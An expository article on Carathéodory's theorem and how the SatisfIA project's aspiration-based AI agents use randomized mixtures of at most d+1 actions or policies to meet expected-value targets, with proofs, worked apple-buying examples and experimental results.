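# Carathéodory's theorem and randomized action mixing in aspiration-based AI agents

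## The theorem, and why a few actions are enough to reach a target on average

Carathéodory's theorem is a result in convex geometry, more than a century old, about weighted averages. If a point in d-dimensional space is a weighted average of any number of points in a set, it is also a weighted average of at most d+1 points in that set. A recent proposal for AI agents that choose actions partly at random uses this theorem, with the probabilities of the actions as the weights.

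An aspiration-based agent has a target, such as an average of three apples, and acts so that the expected result equals the target or falls within a given range. In the usual theory of artificial agents, the agent instead maximizes its expected total reward, where the reward is a single number. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has developed the aspiration-based design since 2023 with the SatisfIA project, a group of about a dozen part-time collaborators as of spring 2024.

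Their motive is distrust of maximization. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that many tasks do not reduce easily to one reward function, and that human preferences are hard to learn and hard to combine across people. Designers will therefore often specify a score that is slightly wrong. An agent that maximizes it may then get a high score in a way nobody intended (reward hacking), or push a measure so hard that it stops tracking what it once measured (Goodhart's law). The SatisfIA group goes further and suspects that no objective function would be safe for a very capable agent to maximize. This is a working hypothesis, which they have not proved.

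### The setting

The agent acts in a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. Dima and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can never return to a state it has left, so every episode ends. For tasks with a deadline, including the time in the state guarantees this. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A pure policy always picks the same action in the same state.

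An evaluation metric is a quantity the task is about, such as apples in stock or euros spent. With d metrics, every step of an episode changes them by a list of d numbers, the Delta, and the sum of the Deltas over the episode is the Total:

$$\tau=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_{t-1},a_t,s_t)$$

Here $f(s,a,s')$ is the Delta when action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Delta and Total correspond to reward and return in reinforcement learning, except that they are vectors and larger values aren't necessarily better.

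The aspiration is a convex set of acceptable expected Totals, which may be a single point. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any proportion, for at most one euro apiece. With o oranges, a apples and a cost of c euros, the aspiration contains all points (o, a, c) with o, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10. This single task has three metrics, and the shape of the set already contains the trade-offs between them, so nobody has to fix an exchange rate.

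### The theorem and its date

A mixture, or convex combination, of points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in d-dimensional space is a sum $p_1x_1+\dots+p_nx_n$ whose weights $p_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. The convex hull of a set is the set of all mixtures of its points. In the plane, it looks like the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. An extreme point of a convex set, such as a corner of a polygon, is one that is not a mixture of other points of the set. A simplex is the convex hull of d+1 points in general position. It is a segment for d=1, a triangle for d=2, and a tetrahedron for d=3.

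> By Carathéodory's theorem, any point x in the convex hull of a set X in d-dimensional space is a mixture of at most d+1 points of X.

In the plane, then, every point of the hull lies in a triangle with corners in X (or on a segment between two points of X, or at a point of X). *Notes on Convex Sets, Polytopes, Polyhedra, Combinatorial Topology, Voronoi Diagrams* (2008) describes the hull as a union of such triangles in the plane and of tetrahedra in space.

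The number d+1 comes from counting conditions. A mixture has to match the target in each of d coordinates, and its weights have to add up to one. If the weights have to be non-negative but can have any sum, d points are enough for any nonzero target. *A Point in the Interior of the Convex Hulls* (Bárány and Qi, 2025) uses the theorem in that form.

A sharper version for finite sets says that x is a mixture of at most d+1 extreme points of the hull. *Minkowski on convexity* contains the argument that links the two versions. If one of the points is a mixture of the others, dropping it leaves the hull unchanged. Repeating this leaves only the extreme points, and the theorem then applies to them.

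The theorem is usually dated to 1907, the publication year given in the 1963 survey *Helly's Theorem and Its Relatives*, by Danzer, Grünbaum and Klee, and in *Introduction to Coresets* (2019). Some reference works instead give 1911, when Carathéodory published a paper on the Fourier constants of positive harmonic functions, and credit him only with the case of compact (closed and bounded) sets. Ernst Steinitz extended the result to arbitrary sets in 1913. The compact case is enough for an agent with finitely many actions, since every finite set is compact. By 1970 the convex analyst R. Tyrrell Rockafellar had called the theorem "the fundamental dimensionality result in convexity theory", a judgement that *Towards the mathematical foundation of the minimum enclosing ball and related problems* (2024) repeats.

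### From points to lotteries

Suppose the agent has one decision to make, and action $a$ has the expected result $x_a$, a point with $d$ coordinates. If the agent picks each action $a$ with probability $p_a$, its expected result is $\sum_a p_a x_a$, a weighted average of the points $x_a$. Every such average comes from some choice of probabilities, so the expected results the agent can reach by randomizing form exactly the convex hull of the points $x_a$.

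By Carathéodory's theorem, any target that some lottery can reach on average can also be reached by a lottery over at most d+1 actions. Two actions are enough with one metric, and three are enough with two metrics, however many actions the agent can choose from. If a target lies outside the hull, no lottery can reach it on average.

The same reasoning applies to whole episodes, with pure policies in place of actions. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected Totals an agent can reach from a state with any policy form the convex hull of the expected Totals of the pure policies. Their proof first replaces a policy that uses memory with a memoryless one that takes each action in each state as often, on average, as the original did, so the expected Total is unchanged. The reachable set is convex, and each of its corners is the expected Total of a policy that maximizes some weighted sum of the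 metrics. At least one policy that maximizes this sum is pure.

An MDP with ten non-terminal states and four actions in each has $4^{10}$ pure policies, a little over a million. With two metrics, the agent can still reach any feasible expected Total by drawing one of three suitable pure policies at the start and following it to the end. (Spreading the randomness over the steps of the episode takes further work.)

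The bound of d+1 actions cannot be lowered in general. For example, an agent may have only d+1 actions, whose expected results are the corners of a simplex, and a target equal to the average of those corners. Each point of a simplex is a mixture of the corners in only one way, and for this target every corner has weight 1/(d+1), so the agent needs all d+1 actions. When d=1, an agent that can buy either no apples or six needs both actions to average three.

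The bound is a worst case, though, and fewer actions are sometimes enough. Danzer and colleagues list the result that d points are enough if X is a connected set in d-dimensional space or a union of at most d connected sets. An agent whose results vary continuously with a dial setting would therefore need one fewer action, and with a single metric it could choose the right setting instead of randomizing. The finite action sets of Dima and colleagues do not have this property.

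Fewer actions are also enough if the agent may miss the target slightly. De Loera, Goaoc and colleagues (2017), in *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg*, report that for any number r up to d, some r of the points have a mixture less than $D/\sqrt{2r}$ from the target, where D is the largest distance between two of the points. With a hundred metrics, fifty actions can come within a tenth of D, and eight actions within a quarter. Whether that is close enough depends on the task, and on whether distance is meaningful when the metrics have different units, such as apples and euros.

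### The proof

The proof starts with a lottery whose expected result is the target x and that gives positive probability to m actions, where m is at least d+2. It then removes one of these actions without changing the expected result.

1. Look for numbers $z_1,\dots,z_m$, not all zero, such that $z_1+\dots+z_m=0$ and $z_1x_1+\dots+z_mx_m=0$. The second condition is one equation per coordinate, so together there are d+1 linear equations, all with zero on the right-hand side. There are at least d+2 unknowns. A system of this kind with more unknowns than equations always has a solution other than zero.

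2. Replace each probability $p_i$ by $p_i+tz_i$ for some number t. The new weights still add up to one, because the $z_i$ add up to zero. The expected result is still x, because the shifts cancel in every coordinate.

3. Since the $z_i$ add up to zero without all being zero, at least one of them is negative. Increase t from zero and the corresponding probabilities fall. Stop as soon as the first of them reaches zero, which happens when t equals the smallest of the ratios $p_i/(-z_i)$ over the negative $z_i$. At that moment no weight is below zero, so the result is a genuine lottery, and it has at least one action fewer.

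4. Repeat for as long as more than d+1 actions have positive probability.

With d+1 actions or fewer, step 1 may have no solution except zero, and the procedure stops. The argument also works when X is infinite, since any particular mixture involves only finitely many points. The procedure is also usable as an algorithm, and takes on the order of $n^2d^2$ operations for n points, according to *Introduction to Coresets*.

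### Four actions, two metrics

Suppose an agent must, on average, bring home three apples and spend three euros, a target we can write as (3, 3). It can stay at home (A) or go to one of three shops: B sells it six apples for three euros, C three apples for six euros, and D four apples for three euros. The agent's task is to meet the target, whereas a shopper who likes apples and dislikes spending would go to B every time.

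The lottery with probabilities 8/30, 5/30, 8/30 and 9/30 does this. Its expected number of apples is (0 + 30 + 24 + 36)/30 = 3, and its expected spending is (0 + 15 + 48 + 27)/30 = 3. With d=2, the theorem guarantees that a lottery over at most three of these actions has the same expected values, so one of the four is not needed.

Finding the shift requires four numbers that add up to zero and satisfy $6z_B+3z_C+4z_D=0$ for the apples and $3z_B+6z_C+3z_D=0$ for the euros. Setting $z_D=9$ gives $z_B=-5$, $z_C=-2$ and $z_A=-2$. Dividing by 30 puts them on the same scale as the probabilities.

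| Action | Apples | Euros | Starting probability | Shift | After adding the shift | After subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 8/30 | −2/30 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 5/30 | −5/30 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 8/30 | −2/30 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 9/30 | +9/30 | 3/5 | 0 |

Adding the shift once brings the probability of B to zero, and subtracting it once does the same for D. Both resulting lotteries reach (3, 3) exactly on average. At least two such lotteries had to exist, because De Loera and colleagues show that a point in the hull of d+2 points always lies in the hull of at least two different selections of d+1 of them. Every other solution comes from adding t times the shift to the starting probabilities, with t strictly between −1 and 1, and gives all four actions positive probability.

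The theorem gives no reason to prefer any part of this range over another. It shows that a lottery needs at most d+1 actions, but it isn't a mistake for an agent to use more.

The agent also does not have to use extreme points. The shift shows that 9D = 2A + 5B + 2C, so D lies inside the triangle ABC and is not a corner of the hull. The extreme-point version of the theorem leads to the lottery over A, B and C, but the lottery over A, C and D also meets the target exactly on average. This matters for an aspiration-based agent because each corner of the hull maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics, so an agent that mixes only corners always picks an action that maximizes one of these sums.

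A lottery with few actions can also fail when the target moves slightly, even if its probabilities are adjusted. Suppose four actions have the results (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the target is (0, 0). A coin toss between the first two reaches the target on average, but no lottery between them can reach a target slightly higher. Steinitz proved that a target in the interior of the hull is also in the interior of the hull of some 2d or fewer of the points. Bárány and Qi note that 2d is the best possible bound. The four actions above show this for d=2, because all four are needed to keep the target in the interior.

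The guarantee applies only to the average. An agent that chooses A, B or C with equal probability gets three apples for three euros on average, but on any single trip it buys nothing, six apples for three euros, or three apples for six euros.

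## Mixing two actions to hit a single target

With a single evaluation metric, two actions are enough to reach any target E in the convex hull, which is now just the interval from the smallest expected result to the largest. If one action has the expected result $x_-$, below E, and another has $x_+$, above E, the agent hits E on average by choosing the second with probability

$$p=\frac{E-x_-}{x_+-x_-}$$

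This is enough for a single decision, but in an episode with several steps, the result of an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards. For example, a robot that walks to the market may come home with three apples or six, depending on what it does there. At each step, the agent therefore needs a lottery over actions and a new target for the rest of the episode.

### Exactly E, not at least E

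The SatisfIA group's standard example is a household robot that buys apples once a week. The household eats 21 apples a week and wants a reserve of five, so with x apples in stock, the household sets the target at E = 21 + (5 − x). The robot must make the expected Total equal E. It buys too many apples in some weeks and too few in others, but the deviations roughly cancel over many weeks if they are not too large and the apples don't spoil.

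The same kind of goal can express a probability. If the Delta is 1 on reaching an acceptable final state and 0 otherwise, the expected Total is the probability of ending in an acceptable state, and E is the target probability.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon (1956), is a different goal. A satisficer searches its options until it finds one that is good enough, so its target is "at least E". Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, points out that a maximizer also meets this target, since the best available result is at least E whenever any result is. According to SatisfIA, a satisficer also still has an objective function for which higher is better, but stops before the maximum.

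Some learning systems treat the aspiration as a threshold, aiming for "at least E". *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) presents a method that adjusts how widely the agent explores based on how far it is from its aspiration level. The suggested uses are power control and inventory management, where supply has to stay above a minimum and a surplus does little harm. The aspiration-based design includes "at least E" as a special case if the target can be an interval.

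### What the agent can still reach

To know which targets are possible, the agent computes the smallest and the largest expected Total it can still obtain from each state. Write $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$. The upper values satisfy the Bellman equations, which express the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$\overline V(s)=\max_a \overline Q(s,a),\qquad \overline Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[f(s,a,s')+\overline V(s')\bigr]$$

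The lower values $\underline V$ and $\underline Q$ satisfy the same equations with a minimum in place of the maximum. All of them are zero in final states, and the agent computes them backwards from there. The feasibility interval of a state is $[\underline V(s),\overline V(s)]$, and that of an action is $[\underline Q(s,a),\overline Q(s,a)]$.

In a small version of the apple task, the robot starts at home and can walk to the market, take the bus, or stay at home. Walking always works. The bus reaches the market in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings the robot home with nothing. At the market, the robot buys one or two packs of three apples.

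| Situation | Smallest expected Total | Largest expected Total |
|---|---|---|
| At the market | 3 | 6 |
| Walking | 3 | 6 |
| Taking the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 |
| At home, before choosing | 0 | 6 |

### A single lottery at the start

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a long post by members of the project, contains a short proof that the agent can meet a target E from the starting state $s_0$ exactly when E lies in that state's feasibility interval. No policy can do better than the maximizing one or worse than the minimizing one, so a target outside the interval is out of reach. For a target inside, the agent computes

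$$p=\frac{E-\underline V(s_0)}{\overline V(s_0)-\underline V(s_0)}$$

and draws once, before the episode begins. With probability p it follows the maximizing policy to the end, and otherwise the minimizing policy. If the model of the environment is correct, the expected Total is E.

This "trivial guarantee" is Carathéodory's theorem for d=1 applied to whole policies, mixing the two extreme points of the interval. For example, a robot that wants 2.5 apples buys six with probability 5/12 and none with probability 7/12.

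The SatisfIA group rejects this method as catastrophic for safety. In their example, an agent has to restore the pre-industrial climate, measured by global mean temperature. The agent might choose randomly between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the expected temperature exactly match the target.

They also consider drawing between the most extreme actions at every step, with a fixed probability. Since the expected Total changes continuously with that probability, some probability must give E, but it is unclear how to compute it. The Total may end up moderate in a long episode, but every action is still extreme. They also expect such an agent to be less predictable than one that draws only once.

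### Algorithm 1

Their own method, Algorithm 1, carries a target through the episode. The state-aspiration E(s) is the expected Total the agent aims for from state s onwards. The action-aspiration E(s,a) is what it would aim for after choosing action a but before seeing the result. In each state, starting from a feasible E(s), the agent does the following.

1. For every action, set E(s,a) to the number in the action's feasibility interval that is closest to E(s). This is called clipping. If E(s) lies in the interval, it stays as it is, and otherwise it moves to the nearer end.

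2. Pick an under-achieving action $a_-$ and an over-achieving action $a_+$, with $E(s,a_-)\le E(s)\le E(s,a_+)$. Such actions always exist when E(s) is feasible.

3. Compute the probability that makes the average right:
$$p=\frac{E(s)-E(s,a_-)}{E(s,a_+)-E(s,a_-)}$$
If both action-aspirations equal E(s), any p will do, and the group uses 1/2.

4. Draw $a_+$ with probability p, and $a_-$ otherwise.

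5. Carry out the chosen action a and observe the next state s′.

6. Rescale. Compute the relative position λ of E(s,a) in the action's interval, and take the same relative position in the interval of the next state:
$$\lambda=\frac{E(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a)}{\overline Q(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a)},\qquad E(s')=\underline V(s')+\lambda\,\bigl[\overline V(s')-\underline V(s')\bigr]$$

The Delta appears in none of these formulas. In step 6, the agent accounts for the apples it already has, because the action's interval includes the expected Delta of the current step, while the next state's interval does not.

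Suppose the robot wants 2.5 apples. Clipping gives action-aspirations of 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying at home. If the two candidates are staying and walking, the robot walks with probability p = 2.5/3 = 5/6 and stays at home with probability 1/6. After walking, it has an aspiration of 3, the bottom of the market's interval, and buys one pack.

If the bus is the over-achieving action and staying at home is the other candidate, p is 1, so the robot takes the bus. Its aspiration of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If it reaches the market, its new aspiration is therefore a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. If it misses the market, its new aspiration is 0. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, which equals the original aspiration. At the market, the robot buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise.

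| Method | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lottery at the start | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 8.75 |
| Stay or walk | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 4.25 |

All three rows average 2.5 apples. Taking the bus involves no lottery at home, but its results vary more than those of the lottery between staying and walking, because the bus is unreliable and a lottery follows at the market. A step's lottery alone contributes a variance of $(E(s,a_+)-E(s))\,(E(s)-E(s,a_-))$, which is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 for staying or walking, and zero for the bus. Action-aspirations close to the state-aspiration keep this variance small, but they don't affect randomness in the environment.

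If the target is 3.5 apples, the intervals for walking and for taking the bus both contain it, so the robot can toss a coin to choose between them. At the market, it aims for 3.5 apples if it walked and 5.25 if it took the bus, to make up for the chance that it would not arrive by bus.

Algorithm 1 can still produce extreme behaviour. When E(s) lies outside the interval of the chosen action, clipping sets the action-aspiration to one end of that interval, and from then on the agent behaves exactly like a maximizer or a minimizer. The robot that walked to get 2.5 apples, for example, buys as few as it can. This is harmless with apples but may not be with other metrics. The group suggests computing the intervals from two more moderate reference policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones. This narrows both the intervals and the range of targets the guarantee covers.

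### Why the average comes out right

As before, the environment is finite and acyclic, meaning that no state ever recurs. The proof also needs a model that predicts the transitions correctly and a feasible starting target. Clipping in step 1 and rescaling in step 6 then keep every later aspiration feasible. The proof consists of two claims, which the group establishes together by working backwards from the final states:

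- From any state s with a feasible aspiration E(s), the expected Total for the rest of the episode is E(s).
- After any choice of action a with a feasible aspiration E(s,a), the expected Total for the rest of the episode is E(s,a).

In a final state, the only feasible aspiration is 0, and the agent receives 0. For any other state s, suppose that the second claim holds for its actions. With probability p, the agent takes $a_+$ and receives $E(s,a_+)$ on average. Otherwise, it takes $a_-$ and receives $E(s,a_-)$ on average. Since p was chosen in step 3 so that the overall average is E(s), the first claim holds.

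For the second claim, suppose that the first one holds for all states that can follow. The expected Total after action a is then

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[f(s,a,s')+\underline V(s')+\lambda(\overline V(s')-\underline V(s'))\bigr]=\underline Q(s,a)+\lambda\bigl[\overline Q(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side equals E(s,a) by the definition of λ. The equation holds because λ is the same for every possible next state, so it can come out of the sum, and the Bellman equations then give the right-hand side.

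Because the environment is finite and acyclic, the induction has a base case and reaches every state. The group expects the idea to extend to environments with cycles or no time limit, with extra work to ensure that the expected values exist. In practice, a correct model matters more than these conditions. If the bus actually arrives on time in only half of cases, the robot that takes it and then aims for 3.75 apples gets 1.875 on average, and the algorithm does not detect the error.

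### Why clip in one place and rescale in another

The agent could also rescale in step 1, moving E(s) to the same relative position in each action's interval. The average would still match the target, and the agent would less often pick a value at the end of an interval, but the results would vary needlessly.

Suppose the robot can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one apple in total. On the first morning its feasibility interval is [0, 2], and the target is in the middle. Buying nothing has the interval [0, 1] and buying one apple has [1, 2], so rescaling gives action-aspirations of 0.5 and 1.5. The robot tosses a coin to choose between them. Either way, its aspiration on the second day is 0.5, so it tosses a coin again. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

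With clipping, both action-aspirations are 1, because both intervals contain the target. If the robot buys nothing on the first day, its aspiration for the second day is 1, and if it buys an apple, its aspiration is 0, so it gets exactly one apple either way.

In step 6 the agent cannot clip as freely, because the environment picks the next state and the aspirations in all possible next states have to average correctly. The obvious alternative is to subtract from the target what the agent has just received. Dumas calls this a hard update and shows how it fails with an agent that aims for 10 and whose first action brings it 15 or 1 with equal probability. After receiving 15 it should collect −5, which is impossible, so it ends with 15. After receiving 1 it collects another 9 and ends with 10. The average is 12.5. To average 10, the agent would have to aim for a total of only 5 in the unlucky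 case, to compensate for the excess it would have received in the lucky one.

### Learning the values: the experiments of 2023

Algorithm 1 computes its intervals from a model, but the project began with agents that had no model and had to learn such values from experience. Dumas tested several versions during a two-month internship with Heitzig and reports that they were promising in the simplest environment but not stable enough elsewhere.

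The starting point was Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the largest estimate in the next state, usually discounted. A deep Q-network (DQN) does the same with a neural network instead of a table.

The simplest change was to replace the largest estimate with a point a fixed fraction λ of the way from the smallest estimate to the largest. Dumas calls λ the local relative aspiration. At λ=1 the agent maximizes, at λ=0 it minimizes, and for values in between it mixes the two actions whose estimates lie just below and just above that point.

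A fixed λ does not give the same fraction of the maximum return in every task. In one of Dumas's examples, the agent moves from the first state to a second with probability λ, and there it gets 20 with probability λ and nothing otherwise. Its expected return from the first state is therefore 20λ². With λ=1/2 this is 5, a quarter of the maximum rather than half. The relation is linear when actions affect only the reward, but in most tasks they affect the next state too. A fixed λ also makes the agent randomize needlessly, as in the two-day example.

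Dumas therefore let the aspiration change from step to step, with the rescaling that later became step 6 of Algorithm 1. Without a model, the agent also has to learn the ends of the intervals, so this version trains three estimators at once, for the agent's own behaviour, an upper bound and a lower bound. The last version, from the end of the internship, first trains two agents with different fixed values of λ and then uses their estimates as the bounds. The two agents can learn independently, and a user can change the target without retraining them.

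The tests used three environments, with rewards scaled so that the best policy earns 1:

- **Iterated bandit.** The agent chooses one of several arms in each round, and each arm pays a fixed amount plus random noise.
- **Boat racing.** On a small grid, the agent earns 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 for any other move.
- **Empty grid.** The agent has to cross a room to a goal square. It earns a reward only on arrival, and less of it the longer it takes.

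With a fixed λ, the return rose linearly with λ in the bandit and roughly quadratically in boat racing. In the empty grid, the curve was noisier and fell at λ=1, where even ordinary DQN was unstable.

For the changing aspiration, Dumas compared rescaling, the hard update, and blends of the two, training the agent on ten targets for each setting. The closer the blend was to the hard update, the better the agent hit its targets, even though only rescaling has a proof.

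The proof assumes that the values are correct, but early in training they were wrong. A maximizer can still choose correctly with wrong values, as long as the best action ranks first. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 6, and the agent estimates the second at 4. A maximizer still picks the second action, but an agent aiming for an average of 2.5 picks it with probability 2.5/4 and gets 3.75 on average. Rescaling has the same weakness at every step, and its three estimators also depended on one another, so errors in one could disrupt the others. The hard update is less sensitive to wrong estimates because it uses the rewards the agent actually received, and an agent that has collected too much can stop collecting.

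The version with two separately trained bounds supports this explanation. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and in boat racing, the behaviour of both agents had settled but their estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling performed as well as the hard update. Rescaling still did poorly on the empty grid, perhaps because the low-λ agent mostly stayed in one corner while the high-λ agent headed for the goal, so each learned little about the states the other visited. Dumas did not test this.

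### The turn to planning, and later learning systems

These problems had more to do with learning algorithms than with aspirations, which the project wanted to study. According to *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, this was one reason Heitzig switched to planning with a known model, along with discussions with other researchers, comments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and proposals for AI that is safe by design. Planning "worked much better", and the group adopted the working hypothesis that the decision rule should come first and learning later. The group also holds that the decision rule must be hard-coded, so that its properties are known in advance and do not emerge from training.

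Dima and colleagues have since proposed bringing learning back in a more limited role. The agent would learn only the values of the reference policies, and the fixed algorithm would choose the actions. With one metric, these policies are the ordinary maximizer and minimizer, which standard methods can train separately. Their preliminary experiments suggest that the approach is viable in this case. The guarantee for the average still depends on how accurate the learned values are.

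Outside the project, the most similar method is the Decision Transformer (2021), a neural network that learns from recorded episodes which action to take for a given state and desired future return. At every step it subtracts the reward received so far from the target, so it uses Dumas's hard update. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) found that it often misses its target by a wide margin. In a simulated walking task, it overshot every target they tried. They attribute this to the network's attention mechanism, which gives little weight to the desired return compared with the states. Their redesign processes the desired return separately so that it always influences the network's output. This reduces the average absolute error by 54.9% in simulated robot control and by 34.4% in Atari games.

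Absolute error is a stricter measure than the one behind Algorithm 1. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between zero and six apples has an expected Total of exactly three, but it misses a target of three by three apples every time. Tanaka and colleagues would count this as a large error, but the agent fully satisfies the SatisfIA group's basic goal. However, Tanaka and colleagues give no proof that their network will meet any particular target, even on average.

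*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal for this kind of control as a family of policies, one for each target return, and uses learned Q-values to bring the network closer to that ideal. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) includes tests on a simulated clinical task that count adverse events as well as the return, because a higher return alone does not make a treatment better. However, the SatisfIA group's hypothesis of a hard-coded decision rule excludes designs in which a single network turns a target directly into actions.

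## Mixing actions when the goal has several dimensions

Algorithm 1 makes the expected Total equal an exact number, but few tasks need that much precision. A household that wants 2.5 apples on average would usually accept any average between 2 and 3. The SatisfIA group therefore lets the aspiration be an interval or, when there are several metrics, a convex set.

### Intervals

The interval version, Algorithm 2, has the same steps as Algorithm 1. For every action, the agent moves its aspiration interval $\mathcal E(s)$ into the action's feasibility interval by the shortest way, and shortens it if it is too wide to fit. The result is the action's own aspiration interval, $\mathcal E(s,a)$. The agent then picks an action $a_-$ whose interval has its midpoint at or below that of $\mathcal E(s)$, and an action $a_+$ whose midpoint is at or above it. Writing m for the midpoint, it draws $a_+$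 with probability

$$p=\frac{m(\mathcal E(s))-m(\mathcal E(s,a_-))}{m(\mathcal E(s,a_+))-m(\mathcal E(s,a_-))}$$

After the action, it rescales both ends of the interval in the same way that Algorithm 1 rescales its single target.

Mixing the two action intervals with this p gives an interval with the same midpoint as $\mathcal E(s)$. No action's interval is wider than $\mathcal E(s)$, so the mixture isn't either. The mixture therefore lies inside $\mathcal E(s)$, and so does the expected Total.

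Suppose the robot from the market example accepts any average from 2 to 3 apples and can either stay at home or walk to the market. Staying has the interval [0, 0]. Walking can bring three to six apples, and its aspiration interval is [3, 4]. The robot walks with probability 2.5/3.5 = 5/7, so the mixture has the interval [2.14, 2.86], approximately. At the market, the robot still has the interval [3, 4] and buys a second pack with probability 1/6. With an exact target of 2.5, it had to buy only three apples if it walked.

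An interval also allows many more policies than an exact target does. The policies that land in an interval usually have some volume in the space of all policies, while those that meet an exact target have none, just as a line has no area in the plane.

### Several metrics

With d metrics, the aspiration is a convex polytope, the convex hull of finitely many points. The order for ten pieces of fruit, for instance, is a flat rectangle in three-dimensional space, since the number of oranges determines the number of apples. SatisfIA gives a climate example with two metrics: keeping warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. A goal can also set bounds on probabilities. If some events should each happen with probability at least α and others with at most β, the aspiration is a box with one dimension per event.

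The feasible results are harder to describe than in the case of one metric, where two numbers per state are enough. Let $\mathcal V(s)$ be the set of all expected Totals the agent can still reach from state s, and $\mathcal Q(s,a)$ the corresponding set after action a. They satisfy

$$\mathcal Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[f(s,a,s')+\mathcal V(s')\bigr],\qquad \mathcal V(s)=\mathrm{conv}\bigcup_a \mathcal Q(s,a)$$

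Here conv stands for the convex hull, and a sum of sets consists of all the sums formed by taking one point from each set. Each of these sets is a polytope, but the number of corners can grow with every step backwards from the end of the episode. Dima and colleagues therefore replace the polytopes with simplices, which have only d+1 corners.

### Where the theorem enters

Dima and colleagues use Carathéodory's theorem implicitly in their construction, though they never name it. By their Lemma 1, the result about pure policies from the first section, d+1 pure policies are enough to enclose any feasible target. They call these the reference policies, and they call the hull of these policies' expected Totals the reference simplex.

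The theorem also limits how many actions the agent needs in a single step. Since $\mathcal V(s)$ is the convex hull of the union of the sets $\mathcal Q(s,a)$, any point in it is a mixture of at most d+1 points that each lie in some $\mathcal Q(s,a)$. The agent can draw one of the actions these points belong to and use that action's point as the action-aspiration. With one metric, the actions are the under-achieving and the over-achieving action of Algorithm 1.

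Neither argument determines which d+1 policies or actions to use. Dima and colleagues choose the policies with a search that starts from a feasible point x in the aspiration set and a random direction in the space of metrics.

1. Compute a pure policy by working backwards from the final states. In each state, subtract from every action's expected result a share of x that is proportional to the remaining time. Choose the action for which this difference points most nearly in the current direction.
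2. Once there are at least d+1 policies, use a linear program to test whether x is a mixture of their expected Totals. A linear program optimizes a linear quantity under linear equations and inequalities. If it finds a mixture, keep the policies in it and stop.
3. Otherwise, take the directions from each result found so far towards x, average them, and repeat step 1 with this average. The search thus moves to the side of x where results are still missing.

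The test in step 2 has d+1 equations, one for each metric and one requiring the weights to sum to 1. A solver that returns a basic solution gives positive weight to at most d+1 policies, because a basic solution has at most as many nonzero weights as there are equations. The same argument proves Carathéodory's theorem.

### How long the search takes

Dima and colleagues could not prove a bound on the number of policies the search has to try, but they conjecture that the average grows in proportion to d. In their experiments, each episode had ten steps, each state had two actions, and each action had two possible next states. Transition probabilities were random, and each Delta was a random number between 0 and 1 for each metric. They ran 1,000 simulations for each d from 1 to 8, and the average number of policies tried was always below 2d+1.

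The number 2d+1 is what they would expect if the results lay in uniformly random directions around x. The search fails as long as all of the directions found so far fit into one half of the space. For k random directions, a formula by J. G. Wendel from 1962 gives the probability of this as

$$2^{1-k}\sum_{\ell=0}^{d-1}\binom{k-1}{\ell}$$

This is also the probability of getting fewer than d heads in k−1 tosses of a fair coin. Getting d heads takes 2d tosses on average, so the search needs an average of 2d+1 policies, or five with two metrics.

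The experiments may be easier for the search than a real task would be. The target was 5 in every metric, about what an agent would get by acting at random for ten steps, so it lay well inside the feasible set. A target near the edge lies in fewer simplices, and the directions around it are far from uniform. However, Dima and colleagues regard two actions per state as a kind of worst case, since the search then has few directions to choose from.

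The search also depends on the metrics' units because it compares angles, so counting cents instead of euros can lead to different reference policies. The rest of the construction does not change when the metrics are rescaled or combined linearly, apart from some optional criteria for choosing actions.

### Choosing an action

At each step, the agent has a state-aspiration $\mathcal E$ inside the state's reference simplex. Let x now be the centre of $\mathcal E$, the average of its corners. The agent then proceeds as follows.

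1. For each of the d+1 corners of the simplex, draw the segment from x to that corner. The actions whose own reference simplices meet the segment form the directional action set for that corner. The set is never empty, because it contains the action that the corresponding reference policy takes.
2. Pick one candidate action from each directional set, and one more, $a_0$, from all actions. This gives d+2 candidates, some of which may coincide.
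3. For each candidate, shift a copy of $\mathcal E$ until it fits into the candidate's reference simplex, and shrink it if necessary. The copy moves towards the corner in question or, for $a_0$, towards the centre of that action's simplex. It becomes the candidate's action-aspiration.
4. Use a linear program to find probabilities for which the mixture of the action-aspirations lies inside $\mathcal E$. Among all such probabilities, choose those that make $a_0$ as likely as possible.
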